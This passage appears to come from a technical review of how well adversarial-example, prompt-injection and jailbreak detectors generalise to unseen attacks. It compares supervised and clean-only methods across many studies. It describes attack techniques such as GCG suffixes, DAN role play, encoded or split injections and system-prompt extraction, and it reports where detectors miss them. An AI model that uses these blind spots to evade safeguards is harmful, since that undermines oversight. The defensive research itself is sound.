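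| Photographs | Training patch, supervised | Training patch, clean only | New patch, supervised | New patch, clean only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, one patch each | 97.6% | 96.2% | 91.7% | 87.5% |
| People, two patches each | 98.8% | 97.6% | 95.7% | 92.7% |
| Mixed objects, one patch each | 95.7% | 84.2% | 85–86% | 71.7% |
| Mixed objects, two patches each | 96.5% | 86.8% | 89–91% | 76.4% |

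The supervised version's advantage was larger on the new patch in all four rows, whereas the overfitting argument implies that it should have disappeared. Among people with one patch, for example, it grew from about one point to about four. Both versions were worse at detecting the new patch, but the supervised one evidently learned something from the old patch that also applied to the new one.

The two patches had the same size and position, which probably helped. Random numbers are also a crude substitute for attacks, and Byrd Victorica and colleagues expect that more elaborate one-class methods could narrow the gap. With 50 fractions instead of 20, the unsupervised version reached 91.8% on people with one new patch, about the same as the supervised version with 20, but it dropped to 62.4% on mixed objects.

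Another weakness of the table is that Byrd Victorica and colleagues report the best accuracy each version reached, so the false positive rates may differ. Not all supervised patch detectors transfer this well, either. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), classifiers that detected familiar patches perfectly did far worse on unfamiliar ones.

### Attacks made against another model

Even a detector trained on an attack method can face unfamiliar inputs if the attacker used that method against a different model. In their gray-box tests, Aldahdooh and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the classifier's training data but not the classifier. They trained a similar classifier, attacked it and used the resulting images on the original. The false positive rates matched those from the white-box tests, which indicates that the team reused the same detectors.

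| Detector, on CIFAR-10 | White-box attacks | Gray-box attacks |
|---|---|---|
| LID, supervised | 67.1% | 30.4% |
| KD+BU, supervised | 46.3% | 26.0% |
| NSS, supervised | 47.9% | 46.8% |
| SFAD, unsupervised | 51.7% | 65.5% |
| Feature squeezing, unsupervised | 43.9% | 44.5% |
| DNR, unsupervised | 27.2% | 29.3% |
| MagNet, unsupervised | 10.1% | 13.8% |

LID's detection rate fell by more than half. On PGD with a limit of 8 steps per pixel, it dropped from 94% to 3%, at a false positive rate of 2%. Both tests used the same attack algorithm, so the detector had learned what PGD looks like when aimed at one particular classifier.

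None of the unsupervised detectors in the table got worse on average, which seems to support the overfitting argument. But NSS was also trained on attacks and lost only one point. This may be because NSS measures pixels and doesn't use the classifier, whereas LID and KD+BU, which lost more, rely on the classifier's internal activity or its uncertainty. The team didn't run the gray-box test on NIC, again because NIC requires so much computation.

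Cheng and colleagues made attacks against one classifier, ResNet-18, and used them on another, VGG-16, which the detectors were protecting. The HEAD detector was trained on clean images, while the supervised LID and Mahalanobis detectors were trained on attacks against VGG-16.

| AUROC on attacks made against ResNet-18 | LID, supervised | Mahalanobis, supervised | HEAD, clean only |
|---|---|---|---|
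| CIFAR-10, all eight attacks | 0.717 | 0.742 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.594 | 0.702 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 0.617 | 0.628 | 0.590 |
| CIFAR-100, all eight attacks | 0.671 | 0.722 | 0.866 |
| House numbers, all eight attacks | 0.743 | 0.769 | 0.928 |

HEAD did clearly better overall than LID and Mahalanobis, but it differs from them in both its training and its features. It was already well ahead when all three trained on clean images and faced attacks on VGG-16. Most of its 45 numbers also come straight from the pixels, so they depend less on which classifier the attacker used. Cheng and colleagues don't report results for a supervised HEAD detector in the same test, which would have separated the effect of the features from the effect of training.

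Their account contains slight evidence that attack examples helped. They first tried LID and Mahalanobis detectors trained on clean images, found that these did quite poorly on the ResNet-18 attacks, and switched to the supervised versions as a stronger comparison. They give no figures for the first attempt. But if the supervised versions were stronger, training on attacks against one classifier helped to detect attacks against another, at least with these two features.

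### Combining two studies

Two sets of results allow a rough comparison of supervised and unsupervised detectors that use the same feature against a new attack. Lee and colleagues trained LID and Mahalanobis detectors on FGSM and tested them on three other attacks (results in the last section). Cheng and colleagues tested the same two features on the same three attacks, but with detectors trained only on clean images. The table shows the AUROC on CIFAR-10, using the decision rule that worked better overall for each feature in the clean-only tests.

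| Attack in the test | LID, trained on FGSM | LID, clean only | Mahalanobis, trained on FGSM | Mahalanobis, clean only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| DeepFool | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The detectors trained on FGSM did better in five of the six comparisons, though none of these attacks was in their training data. The exception is DeepFool with the Mahalanobis feature, where the clean-only detector was ahead by 0.07.

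The two teams used different classifiers, and their attacks may have differed in strength, so small differences in the table mean little. BIM is also closely related to FGSM, which may favour the supervised detectors, but Cheng and colleagues searched for the settings that gave their detectors the best results, which favours the clean-only columns. The figures suggest that a supervised detector can lose a lot of accuracy on a new attack and still do better than an unsupervised one that uses the same feature.

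### Newer detectors

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report strong results, but their comparisons leave the effect of training on attack examples unclear. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) records which neurons an image activates and how those neurons connect, then trains a supervised classifier on the resulting graphs. The paper compares this method with CIGA, an earlier detector that also uses graphs of neurons but trains one-class classifiers on clean images. On CIFAR-10, NeuroTrace caught 99.8% of PGD attacks and CIGA caught 90.1%. For FGSM attacks, the rates were 99.8% and 99.5%.

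Both the graphs and the training differ, and the comparison doesn't include false positive rates. Three of the supervised detector's six scores also exactly match accuracies from another experiment in the same paper, where the training data included every attack in the test. The comparison may therefore show only how well the detector does on attacks it was trained on.

In a separate experiment, Ben Hmida and colleagues tested detection of new attacks by training on white-box attacks and testing on black-box ones, then doing the reverse. The detection rate was 93% for PGD and 100% for the other five attacks. But the percentages imply that each test used only about 30 attacked and 30 clean images, so one image changes the rate by about three points. The attacks could also change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, almost ten times the usual limit of 8/255. CIGA wasn't part of this experiment.

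Mizrahi and colleagues compare U-CAN only with other unsupervised detectors. Two of those detectors did better when they used U-CAN's features instead of their original ones. On AutoAttack, with a limit of 8 steps per pixel, the average F1 score rose from 79% to 84% for Deep k-Nearest Neighbours and from 78% to 86% for DNR.

These scores are higher than a real defender would get, because Mizrahi and colleagues chose the best threshold separately for every attack, classifier and dataset. Doing so requires examples of the attack. F1 scores are also hard to compare with detection rates. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images,

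$$F_1=\frac{2\,\mathrm{TPR}}{1+\mathrm{TPR}+\mathrm{FPR}}$$

An F1 score of 84% could come from a detection rate of 76% with 5% false positives, or from 87% with 20% false positives. A program that flags every image scores 67%, and several of DNR's scores without U-CAN are close to that.

*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) reports that its new detector matches or exceeds earlier ones in simpler settings, such as FGSM and BIM on CIFAR-10. These settings can't separate good detectors from one another, since a supervised Mahalanobis detector already has an AUROC of almost 1 on BIM.

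*USAD* (2026) fixes the false positive rate at 5% but judges images in batches, so it is little use to a defender who has to decide about a single image. With 50 images per batch, it detected essentially every attacked batch once the attack could change each pixel by at least 4 steps out of 255. The paper doesn't directly compare this method with detectors that judge one image at a time, on the grounds that they don't explicitly control their false positive rate, and it treats the two approaches as complementary.

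### The missing experiment

None of these studies combines the same feature, an unseen attack and equal false positive rates. An experiment that did could follow these steps:

1. Choose a feature, such as HEAD's 45 numbers, and fix its settings using clean data alone.
2. Fit one detector to clean images and another to the same clean images plus attacks from one family, such as FGSM, BIM and PGD.
3. Set both thresholds on the same held-out clean images, once for a false positive rate of 1% and once for 5%.
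4. Test both detectors on new examples from the training family, then on other kinds of attack and on attacks made against another classifier.
5. Repeat this with other features and other training families.

The third step is already standard in some work. *Learning to Verify* (2026), for example, sets its threshold to reject 5% of clean images and then reports the detection rate for each attack. The fourth step requires leaving whole families of attacks out of training, because BIM is so similar to PGD that a detector trained on PGD has already been trained on most of what BIM does.

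If the overfitting argument is right, the gap $\Delta$ between the detectors should be positive for the attack family used in training and negative for the others. If $\Delta$ shrinks on the other families but stays positive, the supervised detector would be overfitting but would still be the better choice. The results could well differ between features, as the gray-box results for LID and NSS did.

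The test also needs enough attacks. Distinguishing a detection rate of 80% from one of 85%, with a margin of two standard errors, takes about 460 successful attacks of each kind per detector if the detectors are tested on separate samples. Testing both on the same images usually takes fewer. With 30 attacks each, as in the smallest test above, only a difference of about 20 points or more would exceed that margin.

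## How well do trained prompt classifiers catch attacks from new sources?

Classifiers trained to recognise jailbreaks and prompt injections usually do much worse on a dataset they weren't trained on, even if they were trained on similar attacks from other sources. They also raise more false alarms on new collections of harmless prompts, and overfitting to attacks can't fully explain this. Yet reported detection is near-perfect in some tests that leave a whole type of attack out of training. The results differ largely because the tests vary in how much else changes between the training and test data.

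### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Developers often pool several datasets and test a classifier on a random part of the pool. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared this method with a stricter test on 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets cover jailbreaks, prompt injections, plain harmful requests, attempts to extract a password, and harmless text such as office emails and chatbot instructions.

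The detector is a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a language model's internal activations while the model processes a prompt. Fomin's main version uses logistic regression on the 4,096 activations in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, taken at the end of the user's message.

In ordinary cross-validation, the probe trains on four-fifths of the pool and is tested on the remaining fifth, so every dataset appears in both the training and test data. Its AUROC was 0.996. In the leave-one-dataset-out test, the probe trains on all the datasets except one and is tested on that one. The AUROC over all the left-out datasets together was 0.912. Fomin repeated the comparison with three other language models, and the gap between the two tests ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across all four models.

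Six datasets come with official test sets, which show how much accuracy depends on having trained on the same source:

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy after training on the same source | Accuracy with the source left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
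| Enron | Harmless emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The Enron result is the most important evidence for overfitting. This dataset contains no attacks, so the drop in accuracy is a rise in the false positive rate, from 0.8% to 17.4%. The probe had evidently learned that Enron emails are harmless rather than what makes an email harmless. The other four harmless datasets had lower false positive rates, between 0.4% and 7.6%, when left out of training.

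Some of the lost accuracy comes from the choice of threshold, as it did for some image detectors. Fomin used a threshold of 0.5, but the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on which dataset was left out. Even the overall AUROC doesn't fully avoid this problem, because it ranks scores from 17 separately trained probes against each other (Fomin merged two of the datasets). If one probe gives low scores to everything, its attacks can rank below harmless prompts from other datasets, even if it separates attacks from harmless prompts well within its own dataset.

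But some of the rankings are poor even within a single dataset. When a dataset was left out of training, the AUROC on it was 0.655 for BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, code and tables, and 0.994 for SafeGuard. The results also depend on the language model. On InjecAgent, which puts injections in the output of software tools, the probe caught 99% of them using Llama's activations but none using those of the small Qwen-3.5-2B.

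Fomin's probe missed many attacks when its false positive rate was low. With the threshold set to flag 3% of prompts from left-out harmless datasets, it caught 56% of jailbreaks and 60% of injections hidden in documents and emails. When it flagged only 0.4% of those prompts, it caught about 20% of each type of attack.

### Recognising the source instead of the attack

Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A probe that recognises one of these datasets by its formatting gets the label right without detecting an attack. Ordinary cross-validation can't expose this, because the same formatting appears in both the training and test data. The datasets are easy to tell apart. Fomin trained another classifier to identify the source of each prompt, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

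To find out which features depend on a particular dataset, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features that ideally each stand for one concept. Let $w_j$ be the probe's weight on feature $j$ after training on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight with dataset $i$ left out. The retention of the feature is the worst case over all the datasets:

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

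A feature's retention is the share of its weight that remains when one dataset is left out. For example, a feature whose weight falls from 2 to 0.06 has a retention of 3%, which is what Fomin found for one feature after leaving out the Jayavibhav dataset. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 50%. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 28% were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, the share is 14% with a cut-off of 30% and 56% with a cut-off of 70%.

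Removing all 14 of Llama's shortcut features changed the average AUROC on left-out datasets by only 0.1 points. This is evidence that the shortcuts don't cause the gap. Fomin suggests that other features take over, and doesn't claim that the shortcuts are the cause.

To remove information about the source more thoroughly, Fomin deleted the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. This lowered the probe's accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. Accuracy changed much more on some datasets, rising by 21 points on a set of emails containing injections and falling by 34 points on InjecAgent. The deleted directions therefore seem to carry information about both the source and the attack. This may be why none of seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, raised accuracy by more than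 0.7 points.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, had somewhat more success by adding a short instruction after the user's message that asks the language model to classify the message as malicious or benign. The probe then reads the activations at the end of that instruction. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average AUROC on nine left-out attack datasets rose from 0.90 to 0.94, and the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1% rose from 31% to 51%. That rate still ranged from 30% to 94% across datasets, and the instruction barely helped with Qwen3.5-9B.

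In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one harmless and one malicious dataset at a time. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets, but only 0% to 43% accurate on two unfamiliar sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases was also over 95% accurate on most of the familiar datasets.

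The team then replaced the harmful part of each request but kept the structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When the team also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly let through at least 83%. The probes were apparently responding mostly to the phrasing of the malicious requests.

Each label came from a single source, so little in the training data would have led these probes to learn anything else. More varied training data probably helps. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probes that Wang and colleagues trained caught at most 42% of AdvBench and 29% of HarmBench, while Fomin's, trained on many more sources, caught 91% and 43%. This is similar to the result for images, where a few examples of many attacks were more useful than many examples of one.

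Other detectors may instead rely on whether text sounds harmful. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released injection detectors, one from ProtectAI and two from Meta. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless standalone prompts and kept it fixed while changing the attacks. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. All three detectors did badly on innocuous-sounding instructions hidden in documents, such as an order to reply in code or in another language. A controlled experiment indicated that they reacted to harmful-sounding content and largely ignored whether a document contained an injected instruction. On average, they gave the attacks they missed at most a 1% probability of being attacks, so a low score was no reason to trust a prompt.

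### Leaving out a type of attack

A classifier can still catch most attacks of a type it wasn't trained on. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on all types of jailbreak except one and tested it on the missing type. The AUROC was at least 0.99 for each of the five types. The classifier missed none of the jailbreaks that tell the target model to act as a superior version of itself or to enter an unrestricted "sudo" mode, and 4% of those based on role play or a simulated jailbreak. It missed 8% of those that make an ethical appeal, the type least like the others. For comparison, it missed 1.7% of all jailbreaks when the data was split at random instead of by type.

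These results are compatible with Fomin's, because the test prompts differed much less from the training prompts. All the jailbreaks came from two collections, and the harmless prompts came from one of the two. Three of the five jailbreak types belong to the same broader group, so leaving out one of them still left two closely related types in the training data. Other classifiers, with an accuracy of just over 80%, had assigned most of the type labels, so some examples of the left-out type probably remained in the training data.

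Jailbreaks from the same period can also share vocabulary. Words such as "OpenAI", "ethics" and "guidelines" were common in these jailbreaks, whatever strategy they used. This resemblance may not last. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that a classifier trained on the first month of the paper's data and not retrained eventually became ineffective as jailbreaks changed.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports an even better result on a narrower task. Its detector, AdvGuard, looks for users who try to extract an application's hidden instructions over many queries. AdvGuard links each query to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough. An attacker who keeps rephrasing the same request therefore produces a large group of linked queries, and a neural network classifies the group by the strength and arrangement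 of its links.

The team trained this network on three families of attack at a time and tested it on the fourth. It detected 99.9% of one family and 100% of the other three, with no false positives. The harmless queries in training and test were different, but came from the same sources. The network doesn't use the words of the queries, so a new family resembles those in training as long as it also involves repeated, similar requests. The test was probably also easier than the main ones, in which the team mixed attacks into streams of harmless queries. In those tests, AdvGuard detected 91% to 100% of attacks, with false positive rates of up to 3.4%.

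A trained classifier can still work well on text from a new source if the task is narrow. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) trained a detector for trigger-based injections on Enron emails and tested it on other texts, including Wikipedia articles, with injections inserted in the same way. The AUROC was at least 0.9996 when every text was 100 words long. For texts of other lengths, the threshold had to depend on length.

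Fomin also tried leaving out whole groups of datasets, which helps to separate the effect of a new source from that of a new type of attack:

| Group tested | Accuracy with only the tested dataset left out | Accuracy with the whole group left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

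For indirect injections, including other datasets of the same type in training added less than one point. Most of the difficulty was already present when only the source was new. For harmful requests, including the same type helped much more, because AdvBench and HarmBench are similar and training on one helped the probe detect the other. The jailbreak row is harder to interpret because some of the mixed datasets left in training also contain jailbreaks.

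A harder test changes both the attacks and the harmless prompts. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) does this by pairing injections from a new dataset with harmless prompts that contain attack-like wording.

### How 24 examples taught the wrong lesson

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* uses a dataset designed to remove some of the usual shortcuts. It contains 5,441 synthetic prompts, most of which give the model a task and a quoted document. Both harmless and malicious instructions appear inside the document and after it, so a rule based on position alone is only 54.4% accurate on these prompts. Words such as "ignore" and "override" also appear in harmless prompts, for example in a question about ignoring whitespace in a programming language.

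With a random split, a classifier fine-tuned on this dataset was 100% accurate. When three types of attack were left out of training, accuracy fell to 75.5%. The classifier still caught every attack of the familiar types, even though the documents and the wording of the attacks were new. Among the unfamiliar types, it caught 88% of attacks that split an instruction into two parts for the model to reassemble, but only 18% of attacks that disguise the instruction, for instance by encoding it or reversing its text.

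Adding just 24 examples of split and disguised attacks to the training data raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test with the remaining attacks of these types and the harmless prompts. The improvement remained when the test attacks used different templates from the 24 examples.

But none of the harmless prompts in that test had a split or disguised instruction. A further test used 200 prompts in new formats, half of them harmless, and gave a very different result:

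| Prompts | Correct without the 24 examples | Correct with the 24 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised, malicious | 23.3% | 96.0% |
| Disguised, harmless | 92.0% | 9.3% |
| Split, malicious | 96.0% | 100% |
| Split, harmless | 76.7% | 35.3% |

The classifier had learned to flag the format, not to recognise malicious intent. Its accuracy over all the disguised prompts fell from 58% to 53%, close to chance. The 24 examples would still help a defender whose users never send encoded text.

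Released detectors have the same problem. ProtectAI's second version caught all 300 disguised attacks in the original test, but it also flagged 88% of the harmless disguised prompts, so its catch rate overstates how well it generalises. A detector from the company deepset caught 98% of the human-written injections in the test portion of deepset's own dataset with no false alarms, but it flagged 332 of the 418 harmless prompts in the synthetic dataset. The classifier fine-tuned on synthetic prompts caught only 22% of deepset's human-written injections.

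### Would training on clean data avoid this?

A detector trained only on clean data can still learn the quirks of that data. If anything, it depends on them more than a supervised detector does, because without attack examples it can't learn which differences from familiar prompts matter.

In the earlier example with two features, suppose a new source of harmless prompts lies 3 units from the old ones. The distance detector flags 77% of the new prompts, whatever direction they lie in. The classifier trained on attack A flags 91% if the new prompts differ from the old ones in the same way as A, but only 5% if they differ in the feature that A doesn't change. Training on attack examples can therefore protect against false alarms, because the classifier learns which differences to ignore.

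Fomin didn't test a detector trained only on clean data. The closest comparison is a method that uses Mahalanobis distances to the average harmless prompt and the average malicious one. When the Enron emails were left out of training, this method flagged 7.3% of them, compared with 17.4% for the ordinary probe. But it also caught only 34% of the injections in another set of emails, compared with 71% for the probe, so it may just flag less of everything. It also needs malicious examples, so these results can't show whether a detector trained only on clean data would do better.

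Training a detector only on harmless prompts has a practical advantage, because developers can collect those prompts from their application's own users but can't collect attacks that nobody has tried yet. Using prompts from the application removes much of the mismatch between clean sources. It would also improve a supervised detector, though that detector could still overfit to the attacks in its training data. Training without attacks doesn't solve the problem of disguised prompts. If the clean data contains no encoded text, the detector will probably flag all encoded prompts, as the classifier did after seeing 24 attacks. If the clean data contains plenty of encoded text, encoding no longer looks unusual, and the detector needs some other sign to tell harmless prompts from malicious ones.

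## Can jailbreaks be detected without any jailbreak examples?

A detector can catch many jailbreaks without training on any, but the detectors that do this well have usually learned about harm in some other way. Some train on plainly harmful requests. Others use the internal states of a language model already trained to refuse such requests. Detectors trained only on harmless prompts mostly catch jailbreaks whose text is unusual.

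The task is harder with prompts than with images. Harmless prompts include poems, tax questions and source code, so being unusual doesn't make a prompt suspicious. A jailbreak, meanwhile, can be fluent text that is unusual only in its intent. "How to make a bomb-shaped cake?", an example from *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, is a rare but harmless request. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) give an example of the opposite in *Hiding in Plain Text*. It asks for a film script, which is a common request, but the script has a character describe how to cheat in an online exam.

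Papers on detecting jailbreaks without jailbreak examples differ in the training data they use. Some fit the detector to harmless prompts alone, which is unsupervised detection in the usual sense. Others add plainly harmful requests, such as a question about how to hotwire a car, but no jailbreaks. These detectors have labels for harm but not for the tricks that attackers use to disguise it. Detectors that also train on jailbreaks have both kinds of label, and this group includes a few whose final step uses only harmless data.

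### Perplexity filters

The first detectors of the harmless-only kind measured how predictable a prompt is. A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. The perplexity of a prompt with $n$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The logarithm of the perplexity is the negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity filter is a density threshold applied to text.

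*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested perplexity filters against GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to find a suffix that prevents a refusal. The suffix is usually gibberish, which raises the prompt's perplexity. One version of the filter measures the perplexity of the whole prompt, and another measures it in windows. A longer request dilutes the suffix's effect on the whole-prompt figure. For example, if the request has a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has one of 20,000, the whole prompt's perplexity is 200 when the request is 40 tokens long, but only about 40 when it is 180 tokens long. A window that covers only the suffix gives 20,000 in both cases.

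Fluent attacks pass perplexity filters because well-written harmful requests are about as predictable to a language model trained on ordinary text as well-written harmless ones. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a perplexity threshold worked extremely well on emails containing unreadable attack text but poorly on readable attacks. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), an attack called BEAST raised the average perplexity in only nine of 21 examples and the maximum in two. Perplexity also varied so much between inputs that any threshold would have caused many errors.

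### Fitting a detector to harmless prompts

Newer detectors look inside the language model. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, calibrate theirs, LCF, on just 200 clean prompts. It measures how the internal representation $h_\ell$ of the prompt's last token changes from each layer to the next, and how unusual that change is:

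$$\delta_\ell=h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell,\qquad s_\ell=\left\lVert\frac{\delta_\ell-\mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}\right\rVert_2$$

Here $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the average and standard deviation of each entry of $\delta_\ell$ on the clean prompts. LCF puts the scores from all layers on a common scale and combines them with a Mahalanobis distance, so several slightly unusual layers can together trigger an alarm. The threshold is set to target a false positive rate of 10%, but the actual rate in the jailbreak tests was between 13% and 22%.

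Min and colleagues tested LCF on four language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. DAN prompts tell the model to play an unrestricted character. The last row of the table is a control with no jailbreak.

| Prompts | Lowest share flagged on any model | Highest share flagged on any model |
|---|---|---|
| DAN | 92% | 100% |
| GCG | 65.5% | 99% |
| Softer role play | 62% | 100% |
| Plainly harmful requests | 27% | 92% |

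The 27% is for Llama-3, where harmful requests barely stood out from harmless ones, so on that model LCF must have reacted mainly to the form of the jailbreaks. This fits the finding that jailbreaks caused the largest anomalies in the first few layers, which Min and colleagues attribute to unusual token patterns.

The 92% is for the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, and they take it as a sign that this model distinguishes harmful content even without a jailbreak. That may be right, but the harmful requests could also have differed from the calibration prompts in other ways. LCF is sensitive to such differences. For example, calibration on general instructions did not carry over to emails or questions about code. Harmless requests on topics similar to those of the harmful ones would be a better control.

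This method works much better in a narrow application. When Min and colleagues calibrated LCF on the same kind of emails or coding questions it would later monitor, it flagged every prompt injection written as ordinary text, with false positive rates of 13% to 19%. LCF also caught injected code easily in emails. In coding questions, where code is normal, it caught only 43% of injected code on Llama-3 but all of it on Qwen2.5-14B.

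The same study compares LCF with LLMScan, a supervised detector that trains a separate classifier for each model and each attack. LLMScan's AUROC on jailbreaks was between 0.99 and 1.00 in three of four model-attack pairs. Its average lead over LCF was 0.16 on Llama-3 and 0.03 on Qwen2.5-14B. LLMScan was trained on the attacks used in the test, so its lead measures how much worse detection is without examples of a known attack, not which detector would do better on a new one. LCF also needs far less compute, since LLMScan has to run the language model 65 to 113 times for each prompt.

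### Pictures and text together

Models that accept images as well as text give attackers more options, and several detectors for these models are trained partly or wholly without attacks. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains an autoencoder on only 320 safe inputs and sets the threshold using about 100 more. But it also creates images to go with unsafe texts, so the detector as a whole probably belongs with those that use harmful requests.

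*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares LoD, a detector that needs no jailbreak examples, with GradSafe-Adapt, which trains on attack data. LoD's AUROC equalled GradSafe-Adapt's on one attack and was 1,676% higher on another, UMK, which alters the image and adds an adversarial prefix to the text. Because AUROC cannot exceed 1, GradSafe-Adapt's must have been below 0.06 on UMK, which means it nearly always rated these attacks as safer than the safe inputs. Some supervised image detectors show the same kind of reversal on new attacks.

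*JailDAM* (2025) uses written safety guidelines instead of harmful examples. It converts the guidelines into stored representations of forbidden content and compares each input with them. It then trains an autoencoder to reconstruct the comparison results for safe inputs. The training data contains no harmful inputs, but the method still depends on the guidelines' description of harm.

According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Representational Contrastive Scoring outperformed JailDAM by measuring whether an input is closer to benign or malicious examples, rather than only its distance from benign ones. The likelihood ratio argument predicts this result when the malicious examples resemble the test attacks.

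### Manifold Trajectory Kinetics

MTK, the jailbreak detector that Tehabsim and colleagues retested, uses the openly malicious half of its reference bank, which contains no jailbreaks, in a less obvious way. For each new prompt, it works as follows:

1. At every layer of the language model, it sorts all 1,600 reference prompts by their distance from the new one.
2. It notes the ranks of the ten nearest benign prompts and averages them. If the three nearest references are malicious and the next ten benign, the ranks run from 4 to 13 and the average is 8.5.
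3. It passes the list of averages, one per layer, to an isolation forest, an anomaly detector that checks how few random splits it takes to separate a point from the rest. The forest trains only on lists from benign prompts.

The idea is that a jailbreak wraps a harmful request in other text. In some layers, the request dominates the prompt's internal representation, which lies near those of malicious reference prompts. In other layers, especially later ones, the wrapper dominates and the representation moves towards the benign references as the model gets closer to complying. Benign prompts tend to stay near other benign prompts across layers.

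Although the forest trains only on benign data, the method cannot work without the malicious references. If they were removed, the ten nearest benign prompts would always have ranks 1 to 10. Their average rank would then be 5.5 at every layer for every prompt, so the forest could not distinguish jailbreaks from benign prompts.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* compares MTK with seven other detectors on ten jailbreaks. The table gives the average AUROC for two of the four language models.

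| Detector | LLaMA-2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.940 | 0.923 |
| SelfDefend | 0.848 | 0.855 |
| GradSafe | 0.813 | 0.380 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.776 | 0.895 |
| HSF | 0.720 | 0.710 |
| Gradient Cuff | 0.647 | 0.668 |
| SaP | 0.633 | 0.532 |
| SmoothLLM | 0.558 | 0.578 |

SelfDefend uses a second language model to judge the prompt. HiddenDetect measures how closely the model's internal state matches a direction associated with refusals, and HSF trains a small classifier on the last layer. MTK's results vary much less than the others'. On SAA, for instance, HSF reached 0.976 with Vicuna, above MTK's 0.835, but only 0.002 with Llama-3.

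The table can't show whether training on jailbreaks helps. The paper's overview lists five of the seven rival detectors as needing jailbreak examples, but the experiments exclude another detector, JBShield, because it needs such examples. It isn't clear which jailbreaks, if any, the five were trained on. They also use different features from MTK.

Two sources appear in both the reference bank and the test data, which the paper describes as coming from different datasets. One of them, AdvBench, supplies some of the malicious references and the requests behind the test attacks. This overlap doesn't seem to have inflated the results. With LLaMA-2, the average AUROC was 0.885 for banks that took their malicious references only from AdvBench and 0.884 for banks that took them from another dataset, SafeRLHF.

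The other shared source is OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that sound harmful. MTK flagged 2% of these at a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, while SelfDefend flagged 55%. But OR-Bench prompts also make up a quarter of MTK's benign references, so MTK may flag more than 2% of suspicious-sounding harmless prompts from other sources. Adding harmless prompts that sound harmful to the competing detectors' training data usually reduced their false alarms but often made them miss more attacks. For example, SaP's detection rate fell from 73% to 41%.

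One of the ten attacks translates the harmful request into Zulu. MTK's AUROC on it was at least 0.91 on every model, but the test had no matching set of harmless Zulu prompts, so part of that score may come from detecting Zulu rather than harm. The previous section described a similar problem, in which a classifier trained on a few disguised prompts learned to flag the disguise.

MTK did worse when Tehabsim and colleagues retested it. With ordinary malicious references, it caught none of the SAA jailbreaks on LLaMA-2 at a false positive rate of 5%. A detector that catches nothing at that rate can't have an AUROC above 0.95, yet MTK's developers report 0.961 for the same attack and model. The two teams must have used different prompts or settings. Even in the original tests, MTK needed a fairly high false positive rate to work well. It caught 93% of GCG attacks at a rate of 5%, 74% at 1% and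 19% at 0.1%.

### Learning to refuse from plain requests

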